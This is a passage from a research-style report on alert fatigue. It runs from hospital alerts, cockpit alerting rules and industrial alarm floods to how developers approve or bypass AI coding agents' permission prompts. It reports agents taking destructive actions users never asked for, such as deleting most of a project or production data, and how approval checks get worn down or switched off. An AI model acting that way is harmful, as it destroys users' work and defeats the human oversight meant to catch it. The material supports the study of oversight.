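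Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning ones the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no significant difference. This suggests that the alerts themselves, rather than general overwork, overloaded clinicians, but the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who saw more reminders may have had patients with more complicated problems. Clinicians may also be right to decline a repeat, since their reason for declining it the first time may still apply.

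To test whether clinicians became desensitized, Ancker and colleagues followed responses to six new reminders and found no pattern of decline. This is weaker evidence against habituation than it seems, because the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and responses to a new one that looked like the others could have been low from the start. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

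Doctors may override unhelpful alerts even when they see too few to cause fatigue. Bryant and colleagues found no correlation between the number of alerts and the override rate. Poly and colleagues list that study's override rate for interaction alerts as about 95%.

The timing of alerts also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff told interviewers that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One said they had opened the chart for a specific purpose, and updating the patient's resuscitation status wasn't a priority just then. The reminders in the New York study usually appeared at the same moment, which may help explain why clinicians accepted so few.

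### Alerts graded by severity

If most alerts are minor, showing them all the same way makes the serious ones easy to miss. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to their severity. The researchers analysed 71,350 alerts from one year.

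| Interaction alerts | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |

For the most severe alerts, the tiered system used hard stops, which keep the prescriber from simply proceeding, so the 100% figure doesn't show that doctors paid perfect attention. Doctors at the tiered site accepted moderately severe alerts nearly three times as often, which is more informative. But the researchers didn't assign the designs at random, so the sites may have differed in other ways, such as staff or patients.

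Tiers also require someone to rank the dangers in advance. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, which reports the views of an expert panel, found no clear consensus on how many severity levels to use or what to call them. Companies that compile interaction databases rate drug pairs for a generic patient because they don't have an individual's medical details. One panellist argued that an interaction should count as more severe when an easy alternative exists, since there is less reason to accept the risk. Similarly, the severity of an agent's command can depend on whether a safer command would achieve the same result.

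### A trial of a near-absolute block

A hard stop blocks a prescription unless the doctor makes a special effort to get round it. Strom and colleagues tested one in a randomised trial, published in 2010, of nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, explain more fully how the trial worked and why it ended early.

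The block applied to prescriptions combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taking both makes bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway.

In the trial, half the clinicians kept that arrangement. When the rest tried to order warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already taking the other drug, they saw a window saying that the combination was completely prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To add warfarin, they had to stop the antibiotic first. If they needed to order the antibiotic, they could phone the pharmacy or state in the window that it was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, an exception they used only seven times.

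The researchers counted the block as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not show it.

| | Block | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts shown or recorded | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

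After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. Its effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. Even a warning that people can't simply click away may therefore become less effective over time. The trial compared the block with a phone call, so it doesn't show how much better a block works than an ordinary alert that the doctor can dismiss.

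Each month the researchers also looked for patients whose treatment the block had delayed or prevented, and they found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't receive it as preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because of these cases. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to deny the block to the control group, because it was so sure the block would work.

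The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so the four cases mean that about 1 patient in 13 had a needed treatment delayed or omitted. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Strom and Schinnar say it's unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled.

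The measure of success couldn't reveal this problem because it counted clinicians as responding well whether they avoided a dangerous drug combination or gave up on a drug the patient needed.

### Patient outcomes and machine-learned filters

Prescribing alerts can be useful even though doctors often override them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a recent review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patient outcomes also reported that those improved.

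The review also mentions a study of cardiac surgery in which an alert encouraged doctors to stop preventive antibiotics sooner. Surgical infections rose after the hospital introduced the alert. The advice itself may have been the problem. If so, following it more closely would not have protected patients.

The review's counts may overstate how often alerts work, because researchers are more likely to publish results about alerts that worked. The counts also concern the effect of having alerts, so they don't establish whether patients do better when a hospital removes the unhelpful ones.

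Results for bedside monitoring are less favourable. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, another recent review, covers devices that patients wear instead of being wired to a monitor. Of 48 studies that examined the alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects (such as extra work and interruptions), 14 reported positive effects and 4 were mixed. In some hospitals, staff ignored the alarms or switched them off. These findings concern the burden on staff more than whether patients recovered.

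Machine learning might remove unhelpful alerts without anyone rewriting the rules by hand. One approach is to train a model on each prescriber's past responses and suppress the alerts that person is likely to override. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, single-site studies have shown that this is feasible, but that does not establish that it makes patients safer.

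A filter that learns from overrides could also hide alerts that doctors need. In one study in Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 78% of kidney-related dose alerts, and reviewers judged only 29% of those overrides appropriate. A filter trained on those doctors' responses would learn to suppress alerts that they were usually wrong to dismiss. To avoid this, it would need to learn from case-by-case judgements like the reviewers', which take far more work to collect than override records.

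## Accident reports and alert rules in cockpits and control rooms

Aircraft manufacturers withhold some cockpit alerts at times when pilots could do nothing useful with them. This can hide an alert that someone needed, as can a hospital filter that learns from overrides. But manufacturers decide in advance which alerts to withhold and when, and they must justify those decisions to a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States.

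### How a cockpit ranks alerts

The FAA's certification rule for large aircraft, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must act.

| Rank | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not immediately | Perhaps later | Any except red or green |

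An FAA rule requires warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. It also requires manufacturers to limit their use of red, amber and yellow for other purposes. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA's guidance on the rule, explains that pilots could otherwise become desensitised to these colours and take longer to work out what an alert means.

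Many faults never trigger an alert. Pilots may not need to know that one of several sensors has failed, because the others still supply the reading, but they do need to know if the aircraft's only sensor of that kind fails. When several alerts with sounds occur at the same time, the system should play one sound at a time, and a more urgent alert can interrupt a less urgent one.

The FAA's reasons for limiting alerts are overload and the cry-wolf effect. It warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload, reduce their confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert. The guidance draws on long experience of certifying aircraft, which is valuable but can't show how much each measure helps, as a trial could.

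### Silencing an alert and preventing one

Pilots can easily silence a warning or caution, typically by pressing a lighted switch. This stops the sound or flashing, but the fault and the message describing it remain. If the crew later clears the message to make room for others, they should be able to recall it for as long as the fault lasts. Users can't silence an approval prompt and leave the decision for later in the same way, because the click that dismisses the prompt also lets the agent act.

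The rule is stricter when a failed alerting system produces an alert that interferes with flying. Pilots need a way to silence the alert, but the control must not be so handy that they could use it "inadvertently or by habitual reflexive action". The cockpit must then show unmistakably that the alert is off. The FAA doesn't accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to silence it.

Inhibition happens earlier than silencing, because it stops an alert from appearing at all. Pilots can sometimes inhibit an alert themselves. For example, a crew that plans to land with an unusual flap setting may turn off the alert that the setting would trigger. While the alert is off, the cockpit should clearly show that the crew has inhibited it. A user who turns on an agent's automatic approval for one tedious task would benefit from a similar reminder an hour later.

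### One fault during a take-off roll

The alerting system can also inhibit alerts automatically. The FAA recommends this when an alert could create a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting them to respond, when the crew doesn't need the information, or when one higher-level alert could replace several caused by the same fault. The manufacturer determines which alerts meet these criteria for each aircraft.

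Suppose a generator fails on an airliner as it speeds down the runway. The failure also cuts power to a fuel pump and some cabin equipment, so the alerting system detects three faults. It combines them into one alert about the generator, because the generator failure caused the other two. The manufacturer has ranked this alert as a caution, since the remaining generators can carry the load and the crew can deal with the problem later.

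If a generator fails while the aircraft is moving fast on the runway during takeoff, the system withholds the caution. A startled pilot might brake, and stopping from high speed could take the aircraft off the end of the runway, which is far more dangerous than flying with one generator out. Once the aircraft has climbed to a safe height, the system checks whether the fault is still present and shows nothing if the generator has recovered. Otherwise, an amber light and a tone direct the pilots to a message, which leads them to the right checklist.

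The same invented aircraft would treat an engine fire differently:

| When the fault occurs | Generator failure | Engine fire |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the take-off roll | Caution appears at once, because the pilots can still stop safely | Warning appears at once |
| Late in the take-off roll | Caution waits until the aircraft has climbed | Warning appears at once |
| After the climb | Caution appears at once | Warning appears at once |

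The inhibition in this example lasts perhaps a minute, and nobody has to remember to end it. The FAA also expects the manufacturer to document that delayed or inhibited alerts don't reduce safety. Manufacturers usually show this with a combination of analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests, using pilots of varied backgrounds. They must also consider what would happen if an alert failed at the same time as the equipment it monitors.

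These requirements have been stable. An online copy of *14 CFR 25.1322* (2010), last checked for updates in February 2026, still has the wording the FAA adopted in 2010, and the FAA lists its guidance as active. The previous version dated from 1977, when cockpits used separate coloured lights for each alert.

### Alarm floods in process plants

Refineries and power stations have a similar problem, but their operators often face far more alarms at once. A single fault can cause an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. If a cooling-water pump stops, for instance, the operator may get an alarm for low flow, then others for rising temperature, rising pressure and a falling level in a tank further along. All of these alarms are accurate, but each one after the first makes it harder for the operator to see that the important step is to start the standby pump.

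Explosions and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 led to recommendations about such alarms. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists several in its *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94*, including documenting the operator's response to each alarm. If an engineer can't name a response to an alarm, the plant may not need it. In the pump example, the response to all four alarms would be the same, which suggests combining them as the cockpit does.

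Another recommendation is to limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm, check it and act. A hundred accurate alarms would then take 50 minutes, even if the operator never grew tired or distrustful, and better sensors would not reduce that time.

The same list also calls for a critical alarm on drums that catch liquid before waste gas reaches the flare, where the refinery burns it. If a drum overfills, liquid can carry over into the flare pipework. So the lessons from Milford Haven included both limiting the number of alarms and making sure operators got an important one in time to act.

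### Three Mile Island

The best-known alarm flood occurred at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a relief valve opened, as it should, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

The President's Commission counted more than 100 alarms in the first few minutes, with no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell behind and at one point jammed. Some indicators that would have helped were on the back of the control panel. The company designing the plant had recognised that too many alarms could be dangerous, but nobody solved the problem. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the plant's owner had done nothing.

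The alarms had been a poor guide even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that fewer than 52 alarms had never been lit at one time. When dozens of alarms are always lit, a lit alarm no longer indicates that anything has changed, and an operator has to remember the usual pattern to notice a change.

It is less clear that the flood of alarms caused the damage to the reactor. An indicator light misled the operators because it showed that the control system had signaled the valve to close, not whether the valve had closed. Their training had also taught them to worry about overfilling the system. When the water level appeared too high, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. The Commission concluded that the reactor core would have escaped damage if they had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open. Fewer alarms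 might have helped the operators discover the open valve sooner, but they would still have had a misleading light and training that led them to worry about overfilling.

Agents can create the same confusion between an instruction and its result. An agent's log may contain an entry for a command to back up a database even if no usable backup exists. A developer may rely on that entry when approving the next command, which deletes the original database.

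Software can withhold the right alarms only in situations that its designers have foreseen. Cockpit designers have an advantage over control room designers here, because every flight goes through the same few phases and they can plan for each one. Nobody had systematically checked how the control room at Three Mile Island would work in a serious accident, and when one happened, several instruments went off their scales. An agent's tasks vary more than a flight does, so rules for when to withhold a prompt will be harder to write and test.

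### Korean Air flight 801

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching the airport on Guam at night flew into a hill. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died. The FAA had a ground system that should have detected the danger, but the agency had suppressed the system's alerts almost everywhere within range.

The system, called the minimum safe altitude warning, compares an aircraft's altitude with a terrain database. It alerts an air traffic controller if the aircraft is too low or soon will be, and the controller must then alert the pilots. At Guam, it originally covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles. To reduce nuisance alerts, the FAA installed software that inhibited them within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system then covered only a ring one nautical mile wide, which was less than 4% of the original area and included none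 of the area near the airport.

The FAA meant the inhibition to be temporary when it introduced the software in February 1995, but it was still in place two and a half years later. A review in July 1995 noted the inhibition for information only, because the agency had no established policy requiring a correction. The next review, in April 1997, did not mention that the alerts were still off. After the accident, the FAA could not explain the specific reason for the change.

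FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. If the system had worked as originally intended, it would have alerted the controller about 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB judged this enough time for the controller to tell the airport tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill. A second radar system, whose alerts the FAA had not inhibited, displayed a warning only about 6 seconds before the crash.

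The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for failing to brief and fly the approach properly, and the other two crew members for failing to monitor him. It listed the inhibition as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training. During the approach, the aircraft's own ground-proximity system had called out and the first officer had told the captain to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react properly. It is therefore less certain that he would have acted on a message from the tower, though he might have taken a controller's warning more seriously.

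The FAA also had a less drastic option. Seventeen days after the crash, it restored the system's full coverage after adjusting the software to produce fewer false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alerts a day. If checking each one took 10 seconds, an illustrative figure, they would spend 3 minutes a day on them, or about 18 hours a year. By the reading rule from Herley's kind of argument, that is very little time to spend for a chance of preventing even one such crash in many years. But the calculation assumes that controllers would still check alerts properly after thousands of nuisance alerts.

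During a take-off roll, the cockpit system withholds selected alerts for a short, defined period, and the manufacturer has to show that the delay is safe. At Guam, by contrast, the inhibition applied to every aircraft near the airport, however low it was flying, and continued until someone decided to end it. A permanent allow-rule for an agent carries a similar risk if a developer creates it to stop irritating prompts and then forgets about it.

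### Pilots who switch off terrain warnings

Many aircraft carry their own terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which alerts the pilots directly. Vertical's *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts* explains that engineers first developed TAWS for instrument flights, when being close to the ground always means the aircraft has left its proper path. But pilots flying by sight may stay low on purpose, so for them the same alert is usually a nuisance. The alert's positive predictive value therefore depends on the type of flight, even if the detector works equally well on both.

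Pilots who find terrain alerts distracting can switch them off. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes an FAA warning that this can lead to a crash into terrain, particularly when the weather gets worse and the pilots lose track of where they are. A pilot may have had a good reason to turn the alerts off in clear weather, but they stay off when cloud hides the ground and that reason no longer applies.

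The FAA recommended that operators review their training on the switch. According to Vertical, the FAA did not say what the proper procedures were, perhaps because experts disagree on how best to use the system in low-level flight. In 2017, after a fatal accident in Alaska, the NTSB had recommended a more technical solution. It asked the FAA to find ways to reduce nuisance alerts for single-engine aircraft that often fly below the alerting height, while still protecting them effectively, so that pilots would not have to choose between constant alerts and none.

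### What accident reports leave out

Usually nobody investigates when an alert works and the pilot climbs or the operator closes a valve, so the reports on Guam and Three Mile Island can't show how often crews and operators respond correctly to the same kinds of alert. Reports of agents' mistakes have the same limitation.

At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open as at Three Mile Island, and the operators also interfered with the emergency water. There were no serious consequences, because the plant was running at 9% power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve. Studying Three Mile Island alone could therefore mislead someone into thinking that these errors are enough to damage a reactor, whatever its power level and however long the leak lasts.

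Reading accident reports one at a time also encourages the wrong adjustment, because adding alarms looks sensible after a missed alert and removing them looks sensible after an alarm flood. To choose, an engineer needs to know how often each alarm sounds, how often it is right and how people respond to it. Studies of air traffic control have tried to measure this.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

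An air traffic controller's software issues a conflict alert when it predicts two aircraft will come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to study 495 of these alerts at American centres that handle aircraft between airports. The researchers identified which alerts were true and whether an aircraft then changed course, which they took as a sign that the controller had responded.

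Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58%. A cry-wolf effect should have made controllers at the centres with the most false alerts miss more true ones or respond to them later. Those controllers responded to fewer alerts overall, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they missed true alerts or responded to them late. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper, reports the same result for 497 alerts at five facilities, 47% of them false. The two papers probably analyse mostly the same alerts, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

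This result conflicts with the laboratory research less than it seems to. At the centres Wickens and colleagues studied, between 42% and 72% of alerts were true, whereas Getty and colleagues found clear slowing when only 25% were. The controllers may not have faced enough false alerts to show the effect. Comparing five facilities is also a weak test, because they can differ in traffic, staff and procedures as well as false-alert rates.

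*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that a larger share of alerts are unhelpful, classifying 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft between airports and 91% of low-altitude warnings as nuisances. The estimate depends partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it may count an alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance. It also includes more than false alerts, since an accurate alert is a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the problem.

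The researchers also disagree about what to do. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the software that generates conflict alerts needed no substantial changes, although they suggested improving it for conflicts that are hard to picture. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which found that most alerts got no response and many were very brief, recommends changing both how the software generates alerts and how it presents them. These positions are partly compatible, because controllers can cope safely with nuisance alerts and still be better off without them.

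The reassuring result may not hold where false alerts are much more common than at the centres Wickens and colleagues studied. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns that if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms, controllers might start ignoring the system's alerts in general.

Expertise and independent information may still have protected the controllers. They watch the aircraft on radar throughout, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared, so the alert was often a second check on a judgement they had already made. When an alert was false, they could probably see why, so they had little reason to distrust the next one. But their early action also limits what the study can show about attention to alerts, because a controller who acted beforehand might have avoided the conflict without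 noticing the alert.

The benefit was smaller when controllers could not easily picture how two aircraft would converge. In those cases they relied more on the system to warn them but were less likely to comply when it did. Students in Manzey's experiments also handled unreliable alarms well when they could check them, so in both settings people seem to do better with an independent source of information. A developer who has followed an agent's work and read its script is like a controller with a clear view of the traffic, and might stop a bad command before any prompt appears. Someone who returns from another task to find a one-line request to run an unfamiliar script has much less information for judging it.

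## How people answer agent approval prompts in everyday use

A company that makes an agent can count how often users approve its actions. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code in March 2026 and put the rate at 97% by August. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Refusals fell from 7 in 100 prompts to 3 in 100 between the two posts. Growing fatigue is only one possible explanation. Anthropic had introduced auto mode in March, so some people who would have answered prompts no longer saw them. Newer models may also have proposed fewer actions that users wanted to refuse. Neither post gives the number of prompts, or the users and dates its figure covers.

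The approval rate is also a poor measure of safety when most actions are harmless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. If 1 prompt in 1,000 concerned a harmful action, users who refuse 3% of prompts would refuse 30 in 1,000, and at most one of those refusals would stop a harmful action. Most refusals would have some other reason, such as dislike of the agent's approach, and users might still approve the harmful action. To measure how often users catch harmful actions, researchers have to know which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did when it planted a dangerous command in its test with 1,053 paid testers.

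A single refusal can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives the example of a user who doesn't want an agent to read a password file. The user may object to that one command, or to anything that requires the password. If the agent then tries another route and the user clicks "Allow", the log records one refusal and one approval, but not whether the user changed their mind or didn't notice what they were approving.

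Anthropic says a 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through reflexively, and contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject. The rejections show that users don't agree to everything, but a plan covers many steps and design choices, so users have far more to disagree with than in a command to run the tests. They may reject a plan because it is too complicated or leaves out a requirement.

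A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. Asked why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The rejection rate for plans is therefore a poor guide to how many commands a careful user would refuse.

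Anthropic also chose which of its own figures to publish, and it used them to support a product change. The August post announced that auto mode would become the default on most of the company's plans.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. If the grading is right, serious harm sometimes got past manual approval, either because the user clicked to approve the action or because a standing rule allowed it.

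The comparison between the two modes is weaker because users chose which one to use. If users follow Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, sessions with manual approval will involve more production databases that could be damaged. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs across all sessions.

### Rules that stop the prompts

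Many users have set up their agents to show fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that started a language interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as broad as allowing every command, since a Python program can delete files, send data or launch other commands.

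The post doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or of those who had written a rule. In the first case, 48% of users had a rule that let nearly anything through, and in the second, about 24% did.

Clicking "don't ask again" has a similar effect and doesn't require editing settings. 62% of users had either clicked it for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions. That figure includes people who had done so only once, but 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

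This makes the 97% harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that still appeared. Suppose a developer clicks "don't ask again" on the first of 500 test runs. The log records one approval, although the developer has allowed all 500. The remaining prompts are presumably less routine, so users might refuse more of them. People who bypass prompts also drop out of the count, so the users who remain may be more careful than average.

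A broad rule can be a deliberate choice. Some of the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* paid less attention to prompts when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. In the paper's survey, 82% said they were more willing to grant permission in a sandbox. A settings file shows the rule, but not whether its author had a sandbox or was tired of answering prompts.

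Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Interruptions rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. These figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

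Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stopping it when necessary. That is plausible, and 57% of the developers that Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. But some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, since a user who has turned prompts off can refuse an action only by interrupting. Watching also works only if the user is at the screen and reacts in time. A user can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong module, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone reads it.

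### Reviews of agents' pull requests

On GitHub, an agent can submit its finished code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person reviews before they enter the project. The reviewer can take as long as they like, whereas an approval prompt pauses an agent mid-task. But pull requests leave a public record of the same person's decisions over months, and nobody has published a record like that for approval prompts.

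The 400 reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The change was larger between the very first and very last reviews:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
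| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

These approval rates are far below 97% partly because a reviewer can comment without deciding anything. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. The rise in approval was statistically clear only for GitHub Copilot's pull requests, but the study included few repeat reviewers of some other agents.

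The typical time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That time includes waiting in a queue, so the increase doesn't show that people spent longer reading.

The paper offers three explanations: justified trust in the agents' code, pressure to clear a growing backlog, and habituation. It favours habituation mainly because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

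The decline in inline comments adds little evidence of carelessness beyond the rise in approvals, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. The share of reviews without approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. If approving reviews had no inline comments and the other reviews always had the same average number, that change alone would have cut comments by 20%. Comments actually fell by 22%. The estimate is rough because some approving reviews surely had comments.

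The comparison with human-written pull requests in the same projects is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, they approved the agents' requests about 10 percentage points more often. Better code could explain the change, because the agents received updates during the study and the researchers had no measure of quality. However, approvals tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence that steady improvement in the agents wasn't the whole explanation.

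In September 2026, two of the same researchers and a new colleague published a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026). It used the same 400 reviewers and the same reviews, so it isn't an independent replication. It again found a rise in approvals, from 30.5% to 36.6% when each reviewer counted equally. For human-written requests, *Habituation at the Gate* described a decline in approval, but the follow-up reports no clear direction.

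Yu and colleagues also expected habituated reviewers to write poorer comments. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they suggested an action. None of the four measures worsened with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. So when reviewers did comment, their comments seem to have been about as good as before. These measures don't show whether reviewers were paying attention when they approved changes, because someone who approves a change without reading it leaves no comment to analyse.

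A fifth method, which used a language model to turn each comment into numbers representing its meaning, did find a change. A person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict. But the changes went in different directions for different people, and a reviewer's comments would also change if the project moved on to new problems. Where the changes tended to follow an order, approvals shifted before the technical detail in comments did. A company therefore couldn't rely on the wording of comments for early warning that its reviewers were becoming careless.

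### What developers say about their own care

Researchers can use surveys to ask about attention, which logs don't record. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain.

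Counting every developer who often approved without close review for at least one of the seven action types makes the habit look more general than it is. For any single type, between 21% and 36% of developers did so. Reading secrets or other sensitive files was at the low end and using the internet or outside services was at the high end, so people seem to be more careful where they see more danger. A quick approval may also be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action.

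Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none, a group of only 46 people. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Other differences could still explain it, such as working on projects with more prompts or tending to tick more boxes in surveys. The result casts doubt on whether warning people about incidents would make them more careful, but it gives no reason to think that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

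Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of an agent's code changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. They may simply be more careful people.

The survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* asked 107 practitioners how they handled permission requests, and they could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
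- 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said they approved by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

About 77% of them also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If these reports are accurate, many people glance at routine prompts and save their attention for unusual ones. That may be sensible when reading takes time, but it protects them only if they can see the danger at a glance.

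The answers also depended on the question. Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, compared with 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. People may believe they are attentive without reading every prompt. The researchers think more people have probably grown less careful than admit it. Both surveys relied on volunteers. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask whether people had set up allow-rules, so someone who reported careful approval may have been answering only the few prompts their rules didn't cover.

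Neither survey checked people's answers against their logs. To do that, a study would need to record which prompts each person saw, how long they looked at them and which actions were harmful, and then ask the same person how carefully they had read them.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues studied harm rather than approval clicks, analysing 290 public reports of file misuse by agents. The reports cover 13 agent products between February 2024 and March 2026, and exclude cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Among the reports that made clear whether the damage could be undone, 40% described losses that were at least partly permanent, 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described damage that was easy to fix. People are more likely to report painful losses publicly, so ordinary mistakes by agents are probably easier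 to undo than the ones in this sample.

The 80 reports that involved automatic approval make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode. Comparing these two figures doesn't show how much danger bypassing prompts adds, because the reports cover many products over two years. A fair comparison would need the number of sessions, and the kind of work done in them, with and without automatic approval.

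A permission that makes sense for one task can remain in place after that task is done. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An approval log would have shown nothing unusual, because the important decision was a settings change the user had made for a different task.

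Of the 31 reports with uninformative prompts, only about six also involved automatic approval. In the remaining 25 or so, the main weakness on the user's side was the wording of the prompt. A log would record an approval in these cases as an ordinary "yes", and the user might truthfully say in a survey that they had read the prompt carefully.

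## Experiments on people supervising agents

In an experiment, unlike in a product's logs, researchers can plant the dangerous actions themselves and count how many people stop them.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic ran the largest such test, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

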